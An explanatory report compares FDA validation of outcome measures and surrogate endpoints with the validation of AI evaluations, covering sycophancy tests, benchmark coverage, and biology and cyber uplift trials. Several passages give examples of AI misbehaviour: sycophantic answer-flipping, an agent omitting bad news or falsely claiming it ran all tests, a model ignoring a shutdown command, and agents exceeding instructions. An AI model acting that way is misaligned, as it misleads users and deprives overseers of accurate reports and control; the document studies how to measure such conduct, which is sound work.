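Traditionally, a test that measures the right thing is said to have content validity, meaning that its items cover the concept of interest and the people answering understand them as intended. The FDA's current advice is in *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the third of four guidances on using patients' experience in drug development. It became final in October 2025, when the fourth, on building trial endpoints from scores, was still a draft. The third guidance is not binding, and it mentions "content validity" only in a footnote, as an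 older term. The FDA now asks developers for a set of reasons to read a score as a measure of the concept, each with its own evidence.

The practical work has changed less than the vocabulary. Developers still define the concept, ask patients about it, write items, check that patients understand them and decide how to score them. Then they test whether the scores are reliable and whether they change when a patient's health does.

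### Fifty-one interviews about lung cancer

A consortium run by the Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that develops tools for drug research, wanted a short symptom questionnaire for trials in adults with advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer. According to the FDA's *DDT COA Qualification Review* (2017), the consortium reviewed the literature and existing questionnaires, then interviewed 51 patients from clinics in six US states. Interviewers recorded the symptoms that patients raised themselves and those they mentioned only when prompted.

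The researchers used saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new concepts, to judge whether they had done enough interviews. They divided the transcripts into six groups and noted where each symptom first appeared. Patients in the first nine interviews described 40 symptoms. The next nine interviews added two, the nine after that added one, and the last 24 added none. Saturation is good evidence that more interviews with similar patients would add little, but patients in other countries might still describe something new.

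At a two-day meeting, clinicians, measurement specialists and consortium members cut the 43 symptoms to 11. They considered how many patients had mentioned each one, how often patients had raised it unprompted, and how severe and bothersome it was. They dropped weight loss, although patients considered it important, because trials weigh patients anyway. They then drafted nine questions about the previous seven days.

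The researchers then tested comprehension by interviewing 20 patients, who answered the draft questions and explained what they thought the questions meant. The first four patients had trouble with eight of the nine questions because of a numeric rating scale. One man rated his cough 2 and then said he didn't cough. The researchers switched to verbal answers such as "very severe" and dropped a question about coughing up blood, which few patients experienced. Most of the ten patients in the second round thought "short of breath" and "difficulty breathing" meant much the same thing, so the researchers merged those questions. The last six patients had no difficulty with the seven remaining questions.

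### From answers to a score

Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points. Cough, breathlessness and poor appetite have one question each. Pain and fatigue have two each, which are combined so that neither symptom counts twice. For pain, which is asked about in the chest and elsewhere, only the worse answer counts. For fatigue, the two answers are averaged. A patient who answers 2 for cough, 1 and 3 for pain, 2 for breathlessness, 3 and 2 for fatigue and 1 for appetite scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 2.5 + 1, or 10.5 out of 20.

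The consortium tried the questionnaire on 152 patients. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together, was 0.78. About a week later, 148 patients answered again, and 90 of them rated the overall severity of their illness the same as before. Among those 90, the two sets of scores agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.87 out of 1. Scores also correlated with those on an established lung cancer questionnaire and were higher in patients who considered themselves sicker.

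The FDA's reviewers still had doubts. Patients answered the "low energy" and "tire easily" questions so similarly that one might be redundant, and the reviewers noted that the two questions may not capture the mental side of fatigue. The 43 percent of patients who also had COPD, the lung disease in the fibrinogen case, tended to answer differently from equally ill patients without it.

The consortium also had not shown that scores change when patients get better or worse, which would have required following more patients for longer. The FDA qualified the questionnaire anyway on April 4, 2018. Its *Qualification of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Symptom Assessment Questionnaire (NSCLC-SAQ)* (2018) told companies to establish in early trials whether the score detects change, and how large a change matters to a patient, before using it to support claims on a drug's label. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues'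 *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (2025) found no approved drug that had relied on the questionnaire by October 2024.

During the review, the FDA also narrowed the description of the concept, because the questionnaire's seven questions cannot cover every effect of lung cancer. The agency's cancer reviewers recommended specifying that it measures "common" symptoms, and the final statement lists the five covered.

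### Counting expert votes

The lung cancer team chose its symptoms by discussion. A more mechanical method comes from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who proposed it in 1975 for employment tests. Each of *N* experts says whether an item is essential to the concept, and *n* is the number who say yes. The content validity ratio is:

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

With ten experts, *N*/2 is 5. If all ten call an item essential, the ratio is (10 − 5)/5, or 1. Nine votes give 0.8, eight give 0.6, five give 0 and two give −0.6. A positive ratio means that more than half of the experts consider the item essential.

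A bare majority is weak evidence, since experts who voted by tossing coins would often produce one. Ten such experts would give an item eight or more votes about 5.5 percent of the time, and nine or more about 1.1 percent of the time. A developer who wants less than a 5 percent chance of an item passing by luck should therefore keep only items with at least nine votes. Even then, if the experts voted this way on all 150 biology questions, one or two would probably pass.

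A more serious limitation of the ratio is that experts vote only on the items they are shown. Ten biologists might call all 150 questions essential without noticing that none deals with contaminated cell cultures. To catch such gaps, the developer could ask the experts to list the common ways experiments fail before showing them any questions, and then compare the list with the test.

### Building a test for sycophancy

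Of the FDA's types of clinical outcome assessment, performance tasks such as the timed walk are closest to an AI evaluation. But patients in the lung cancer project told the researchers which symptoms mattered as well as answering the questions. An AI model can only answer the questions, so developers need to learn what matters from people who know how the behavior appears in practice, such as users, staff who supervise AI agents and investigators of past incidents. Similarly, the FDA accepts that when a concept is remote from patients' daily lives, clinicians or other experts may have to judge whether the tasks cover it.

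Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. To build a test for it, developers could interview users and read real conversations in batches, recording each new form of the behavior until several batches in a row produced nothing new. A model might abandon a correct answer when the user objects, praise a hopeless business plan, or shade the facts to suit the user's politics. But the list would go out of date faster than a list of cancer symptoms. A coding agent, for example, can please its user by leaving bad news out of a progress report, a form that might never appear in ordinary chat.

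Each form then becomes a set of test items. In one item, the user asks for 17 times 24, the model correctly answers 408, and the user replies, "I'm pretty sure that's wrong." The model fails if it then changes its answer.

Instead of comprehension interviews, evaluators can read transcripts to see whether models fail for the reason the test assumes. For example, a model might change its answer because it misread the objection as a new question. Transcripts also expose undeserved passes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten AI agent benchmarks it examined. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks.

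Evaluators can also vary the wording of the user's objection. Rephrasing it without changing its meaning should barely move the score, while changing its meaning should move the score in a predictable direction. If a model abandons correct answers as often after a neutral "Can you check that?" as after an annoyed objection, the test is probably measuring unsteadiness more than deference to the user. Rewording is less informative if the model can recognize that it is being tested.

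How to score a sycophancy test depends on whether sycophancy is one trait or a collection of separate habits. The FDA distinguishes between items that reflect a single underlying trait and items that together make up a concept, as dressing, eating and washing make up basic daily activities. If sycophancy is one trait, models that flatter users should also tend to abandon correct answers, and evaluators can check whether the scores rise and fall together. If it is a collection of habits, the scores need not be related, but evaluators have to justify how much each one counts. A regulator would presumably give more weight to endorsing a dangerous medical decision than to praising a bad poem.

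Human or AI judges have to score many of these items, and they may disagree. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 on such a measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, for any score that decides whether a model may be released. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the survey does not show how common the omission is across the field.

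AI evaluators have some advantages over the lung cancer team. More than a third of the patients who took the second test no longer rated their illness the same, so the researchers could not use their answers to check reliability. A saved version of a model stays the same, and evaluators can run it a thousand times. To test a questionnaire's sensitivity to change, researchers could not ethically make cancer patients sicker, but AI evaluators can train copies of a model to be more or less sycophantic and check whether the score changes accordingly.

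### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

The developers of a single test can check its coverage against their own list of behaviors, while a regulator can check the coverage of a whole collection of tests against the law. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked a collection of tests against the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioral tendencies that developers should consider when assessing severe risks.

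The team gathered 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. More than 100,000 questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, three capabilities the team links to humans losing control of AI.

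Those zeros are believable, but the choice of benchmarks largely explains them. All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and two of them, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BBQ (a test of social bias), supply 89 percent of the items. Exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The team excluded coding benchmarks, including one that tests models on real software problems. It also excluded a biosecurity benchmark that, by the team's own count, both OpenAI and Anthropic use. The team acknowledges that companies commission specialized tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo, but it did not examine those tests.

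The totals also need caution. The MMLU figure of 115,700 appears to include about 100,000 practice questions from the public download, while the test whose results developers report has about 14,000. Including the practice questions inflates the share of questions classed as testing whether a model makes things up, because the team generally counted a wrong answer to a factual question as made up.

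To check Gemini's labels, experts classified 597 of the questions themselves. Their agreement with Gemini, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But if only 31 questions in the collection concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 will probably contain none. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini recognizes the rare categories that matter most here.

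A correctly labeled question can still be a poor measure. Prandi and colleagues note that 813 questions were labeled as testing misalignment, a conflict between a model's behavior and human intentions, but that most of them test knowledge of ethical theory. A model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its instructions.

The study supports the conclusion that a developer cannot use popular exam-style benchmarks to show that it has assessed loss of control. This conclusion is narrower than the abstract suggests, and it leaves open whether suitable tests exist elsewhere. Caban obscures this limit when he describes the finding as covering the "entire public benchmark corpus".

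### Matching the claim to the test

A test with narrow coverage can still support a narrow claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for judging AI evaluations on this idea. It distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra problems, from a construct, which they can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

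The framework asks five questions about a claim:

- Does the test cover the relevant cases?
- Do its scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later outcomes?
- Does it capture the intended concept and little else?
- Do the results hold in other settings?
- What happens when people act on the scores?

Comprehension interviews and expert votes mainly help with the first and third of these.

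In a 2025 policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI*, the same group (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues) applies the questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science problems. They conclude that a high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of expertise across specialized sciences, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They find little support for the claim that a high score demonstrates general reasoning. To support that claim, developers would need to show that models with high scores also do well on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles.

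The FDA and Salaudeen's group both take their definition of validity from the same 2014 standards for educational and psychological testing, so the underlying theory already applies to both fields. But the group calls its own ratings of GPQA subjective, and the framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, so a regulator would still have to decide that.

Caban offers a formula for combining a test's weaknesses. In his example, flawed tasks reduce the test's validity by 30 percent, unrealistic simulated users by 20 percent and poor judging by 25 percent. Multiplying the remaining fractions (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) leaves 42 percent. The formula is useful for showing that several moderate flaws can ruin a test. But he presents it as a rule of thumb and could not estimate the judging term for any of the benchmarks he examined, so a regulator could not use it to calculate whether a test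 should qualify.

### Self-reports and disputed concepts

The FDA relies on patients' own reports of pain because nobody else can feel it. A model's explanation of its behavior is much weaker evidence. The model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, and training may reward convincing explanations even when they are inaccurate. For example, a model might abandon the answer 408 because the user sounded annoyed, then generate an explanation that cites an arithmetic error.

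Patients make mistakes too, but a follow-up question was enough to reveal the one made by the man with the nonexistent cough. Evaluators should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it with an experiment. They can remove the annoyed tone, leave everything else the same and see whether the model still changes its answer.

The FDA takes a similar approach to patients who cannot report their own symptoms. It discourages asking a parent how badly a baby itches, since the parent would be guessing, and recommends asking how often the baby scratches. AI evaluators can likewise record what a model does without claiming to know why. But some of the concepts regulators care about seem to depend on why the model acts as it does.

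Evaluators can define deception in different ways. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran every software test when it ran only half. If deception requires an intention to mislead, evaluators have to rule out an honest mistake, and they can't reliably do that by asking the agent. If any false statement counts, the evaluation will record ordinary errors as deception. Two competent teams could choose different definitions and report very different rates of deception for the same model.

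Loss of control has the same problem. Experts cannot vote on which items are essential to it until they agree on what it is, and published definitions differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official ones. The EU code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of AI risks, describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that ignores a shutdown command until an engineer cuts the power arguably meets the first definition but not the second. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a third, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. It also notes that many evaluations report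 scores without connecting them to loss of control.

A regulator could avoid the dispute by narrowing the concept, as the FDA did with the lung cancer questionnaire. It could qualify a test of how often coding agents make false statements about the work they have done, rather than a test of deception. Evaluators could check each statement against a log of the agent's actions without settling what the agent intended. However, an agent could pass and still mislead people by leaving things out, so its developer could not cite the score as proof that the agent is honest.

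## How can a score be shown to predict what happens in the world?

A test can measure the right thing and still predict poorly what happens in the world. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, on the plausible assumption that this would reduce deaths.

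The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, tested that assumption. The investigators gave each patient a drug and kept only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to stay on the drug, either encainide or flecainide, and 743 to switch to a placebo. Although the drugs had suppressed extra beats in all of these patients, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients taking a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 taking the placebo (3.5 percent).

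Extra beats are a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs apparently caused fatal rhythm disturbances.

### From correlation to surrogate

As with kidney volume, showing that patients with worse readings have worse outcomes is not enough. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators also want trials showing that a treatment's effect on the marker captures its effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats failed that test, and treatments that raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have not consistently reduced heart attacks and other cardiovascular events.

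To check this, statisticians treat each trial as a single data point. They compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome, and ask how closely the two effects agree from trial to trial. Suppose five trials have each compared a different bone drug with a placebo. The numbers are invented:

| Trial | Gain in bone density | Reduction in fractures | Reduction predicted from density | Squared error |
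|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 12% | 4 |
| B | 2% | 25% | 21% | 16 |
| C | 3% | 25% | 30% | 25 |
| D | 4% | 45% | 39% | 36 |
| E | 5% | 45% | 48% | 9 |

The predictions come from the straight line that best fits the five trials. The line starts at 3 percent and rises by 9 percentage points for each extra point of density. Its squared errors add up to 90. Predicting the average reduction, 30 percent, for every trial would give squared errors adding up to 900. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation that density accounts for, which is 1 − 90/900 = 0.90.

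Adding a sixth drug that raises density by 6 percent but prevents no fractures lowers the R² to about 0.01. Within each of the six trials, patients with denser bones might still have fewer fractures, so a researcher who looked only at individual patients could miss the problem.

### Bone density

The sixth drug is modeled on fluoride. Companies once used bone mineral density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, but it lost credibility in the 1990s after a major trial found that fluoride raised density without reducing fractures. According to IFP, a science policy think tank, later research found that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle.

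In 2013, academics founded the SABRE project to find out whether bone density was a sound surrogate for fractures. They pooled data on individual patients from trials that had recorded both. Femtech Insider's *FDA Qualifies Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026) gives the total as 52 randomized trials and 160,000 patients. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of density had a trial-level R² above 0.65, which researchers often treat as the threshold for a strong surrogate. An R² of 0.65 still leaves about a third of the variation between trials unexplained.

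The experience with fluoride made it important to check that the relationship between bone density and fractures did not depend on how a drug works. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that it holds for drugs with different mechanisms and trials with different designs. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used repeated random sampling in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* to test whether density could replace fractures as the outcome measured in future trials, and concluded that it could. SABRE's leaders took part in both analyses, so neither is an independent check. A new drug could act on bone in a way that none of the pooled trials covered. IFP argues that the animal tests companies now run before human trials would catch another drug like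 fluoride.

The project took 12 years on a budget of about $2 million, even though the trials were already complete. IFP's interviews with the project's leaders suggest that finding the data and negotiating access took more time than the science. The team sent the FDA its letter of intent in 2018, and the agency accepted the team's qualification plan in 2022. On December 19, 2025, density became the first surrogate endpoint to complete the FDA's biomarker program.

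The FDA (2025) qualified the measure described earlier, the change in total hip density after 24 months, measured by an X-ray scan called DXA. Companies can use it instead of fractures in phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs for post-menopausal women at risk of fracture. The ruling does not cover men, although the agency notes that fractures linked to osteoporosis affect one in four men over 50. IFP expects trials to shrink from at least 10,000 participants to between 500 and 1,000. It also expects them to take less than 18 months, which is too optimistic because the measure requires 24.

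The FDA can also check surrogates after it has relied on them. In October 2025, days before he resigned as head of the agency's drug center, George Tidmarsh said it would compare the surrogates behind past accelerated approvals with patients' later outcomes, in cancer and other diseases. According to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025), he also urged companies to avoid follow-up trials in which patients switch between treatments. If patients on the comparison treatment move to the new drug, the trial may no longer show whether the drug prolongs life.

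### The outcome for an AI evaluation

In the hypothetical biology evaluation with 150 questions, the score is the surrogate. The outcome that matters is whether people use the model to cause harm, and no one could run a trial to measure that. Researchers can measure an intermediate step by comparing how well people do a related task with and without the model. They usually call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that may not exist and because different groups of researchers use it for different questions.

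A trial-level analysis of the biology test would have one data point per model. Researchers would plot each model's score against its effect on what people achieve, and see how well the score predicts the effect. They would need to include some models whose scores developers had deliberately lowered, for example by training the model to forget certain facts. Otherwise they could repeat the mistake about extra heartbeats. Models with low scores might generally be less dangerous, but lowering a capable model's score might leave most of the danger in place.

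Few trials exist to supply those data points, but the largest ones already allow a rough comparison between scores and human results.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If such scores were a good surrogate, models of that generation should have been very useful to beginners in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested whether they were that summer.

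*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

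Four participants with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

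Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

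One likely reason for the gap between expert-level scores and these results is that models can't teach manual skill through text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that participants also made mistakes unrelated to manual skill. One task required choosing the right DNA fragments from a list of 17. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right ones, but many had requested wrong fragments as well, and only 29 used both the right fragments and the right assembly method. Twelve of those 29, or 41 percent, completed the task.

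That percentage may overstate the group's manual skills, since people who chose the right fragments were probably more able in other ways too. The models' bad advice still matters for choosing a test, because a benchmark that asked models to choose fragments in response to novices' vague questions might have predicted the result better than one with questions written by experts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poor questions better.

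The choice of outcome also makes a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted biology benchmarks on a computer, some using AI models from much the same generation. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). A regulator would conclude that benchmark scores predict large uplift if the accepted outcome were answers on a screen, but not if it were laboratory results.

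Other laboratory trials are too small to settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of such work tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies and lists the pilot as having ten participants and a trend in favor of AI. It also lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants and no evidence of uplift. By comparison, SABRE used 52 trials. Even the Active Site result is hard to plot against a score, because participants could switch freely between models.

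### Software developers

Trials with software developers face fewer safety constraints, and they show how hard it is to keep measuring uplift once people depend on AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterward, they still believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

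That result is a reason not to use people's impressions as the outcome. It applied to early 2025 models and to developers working on code they already knew, so METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by an estimated 4 percent for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase).

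METR (2026) considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusals more likely.

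One solution is to give everyone AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can include people who would refuse to work without AI, and it suits a trial-level analysis because it links the difference between two models to a difference in human results. But the pilot covered a single task, and the design does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

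Faster coding may not mean more finished software, either. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent more of it back for changes. A benchmark score might therefore predict coding speed well but overstate the effect on a company's output.

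### How quickly the evidence ages

Women's bones work the same way today as they did in SABRE's oldest trials, but AI models change while a trial is under way. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

Two cybersecurity studies show how much can change in a few months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, completed in January 2026, that gave a random half of 157 participants access to AI and asked all of them to attempt three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

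The team published those results on May 28. Less than a month later, it reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents available in April could solve every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, and that the person running them needed no knowledge of hacking. Both results can be right, because the first study tested people using chatbots, while in the second, agents did nearly all the work. But a regulator who had used the first study to set a threshold would have had to replace that threshold almost immediately. The second study does not show that the same agents would succeed against a well-guarded network, because nobody was defending the practice systems.

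Researchers also cannot tell whether higher scores predict greater uplift once every new model gets nearly every question right. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models. A set of harder tasks still does, and recent improvements are concentrated on those.

The trials give a regulator reason to distrust high scores as forecasts of what people can achieve. In biology, expert-level scores in 2025 came with little or no increase in completed laboratory work. But the trials do not justify assuming the same gap between scores and results for later models, because the gap came partly from errors that newer models no longer make, and because agents can remove the need for human skill.

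### When the outcome is a catastrophe

Researchers can count the software people produce, but a regulator worried about a deliberately caused pandemic has no such count and could not wait for one. A regulator could learn little even from a long record without an attack. If attacks happened at random and none occurred in ten years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Any validation study therefore needs an intermediate outcome that is common enough to measure and close enough to the harm to be informative.

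Laboratory uplift trials are the strongest candidate for checking benchmark scores on biological misuse. Random assignment shows what the model contributed, and whether cells grow or die doesn't depend on judges' opinions. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people for more than a year. The METR researcher proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. At that rate, matching SABRE's 52 trials would take 26 years. However, most of the cost is fixed, so a single trial could compare several models and supply several data points.

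These trials differ from a real attack in several ways. They use harmless substitutes for safety, and Active Site supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, which makes the work easier than in reality. On the other hand, an attacker might be more skilled, have more than eight weeks, or use the models more effectively. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of an experiment, which a model could have used to spot problems. Nobody knows whether the trials overstate or understate the danger overall. Trials of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

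In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and judges rate their plans. This can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory could safely include, and it can be completed between the end of a model's training and its release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes such a test of the AI company Reflection's Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model called Kimi K3. The plans were graded against 14 features that a workable protocol should have. The difference in scores between the Beam and Kimi K3 plans was not statistically significant, and no one tried the plans in a laboratory.

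AI tends to look more useful in tests of written plans than in tests of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a trial with expert red-teaming in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. Claude Opus 4 was also among the models that Active Site's participants could use. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and participants differed, but a regulator should not treat a good plan as equivalent to a finished experiment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* also lists an older red-team exercise, with 15 teams, that found no significant difference even in the plans.

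Incident data have the advantage of recording real harm. They are most promising for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for researchers to count them. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity online. To validate a test with it, researchers would have to know which model an attacker used, and attackers have good reason to hide that. They would also have to separate the effect of a model's ability from the effects of its popularity and safeguards, because a weak model with many users could appear in more incidents than a powerful one with few.

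Incident data may be the only one of the three that works for loss of control. An uplift trial compares people working with and without an AI model, so it doesn't apply when the model acts on its own. Developers could record how often their agents exceed instructions in everyday work and check whether a pre-release test predicted that rate. But a test that predicts frequent minor incidents might not predict a rare disaster, which could have different causes.

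Even a perfect uplift trial doesn't show how much laboratory success raises the risk of a catastrophe. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records about the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when respondents imagined that, in a repeat of the Active Site trial, 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

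Before learning the real results, the same group had predicted that 27 percent of novices would succeed with AI, about five times the actual figure. With enough trials, a regulator could qualify the biology test as a predictor of what novices achieve in a laboratory. The regulator would still have to rely on estimates like the group's to get from laboratory results to the risk of a pandemic.

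## How much evidence should a tool need, given what depends on it?

No test predicts perfectly, so a regulator has to decide how often a tool may be wrong. The FDA bases this decision on how the result will be used, and asks for more evidence when a mistake could harm patients than when its consequences would be minor. The agency has applied this principle in two draft guidances, one on biomarkers and one on AI models. Friends of Cancer Research has proposed a third version, which would replace the single qualification decision with four tiers.

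### The 2018 framework for biomarkers

In its draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the FDA acknowledged that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had slowed biomarker development. It asked requestors to describe the need for the biomarker, its context of use, and the benefits and risks of relying on it. The need depends on which tools investigators already have, what the new one would add and whether patients lack good treatments.

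The requestor assesses the risks by considering what would happen if the biomarker were misleading. Suppose a blood test is meant to give early warning of liver damage during a trial. If it misses the damage, participants keep taking a drug that is hurting them. If it gives a false alarm, the company may abandon a good drug. Investigators can limit the first risk by continuing their usual safety checks alongside the new test.

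The FDA may accept weaker evidence when the benefits far outweigh the risks or investigators can limit the harm from a mistake, and it expects stronger evidence when the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks. The best evidence comes from studies designed in advance to test the link between a biomarker and the outcome. But the agency also considers older trials, patient registries and case reports, and some uses need no clinical trial data. A company might therefore use a biomarker to choose doses at first, and then as a trial endpoint when more data are available.

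The FDA sets no minimum strength for the link between a biomarker and an outcome. One difficulty is that the accepted measure of the outcome may itself be poor. Researchers usually judge new markers of kidney injury against creatinine, a substance in the blood, although creatinine misses some injuries and also rises for other reasons. A new marker might disagree with creatinine because the new marker is better, so in such cases the agency considers all the available data together. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they check a test, because they have no agreed way to identify which models are truly dangerous.

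The framework describes what raises or lowers the standard of evidence, but requestors cannot use it to calculate whether they have met that standard. The FDA planned to issue a revised draft and more detailed guidance, but in August 2026 it still listed the 2018 version as a draft.

### Seven steps for AI models

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same principle to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Here the AI model is the measuring instrument, like a scanner, and the drug is what the agency is judging. The guidance does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or draft documents. It recommends seven steps:

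1. State the question that the AI model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible enough, given that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

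Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI model's output counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be.

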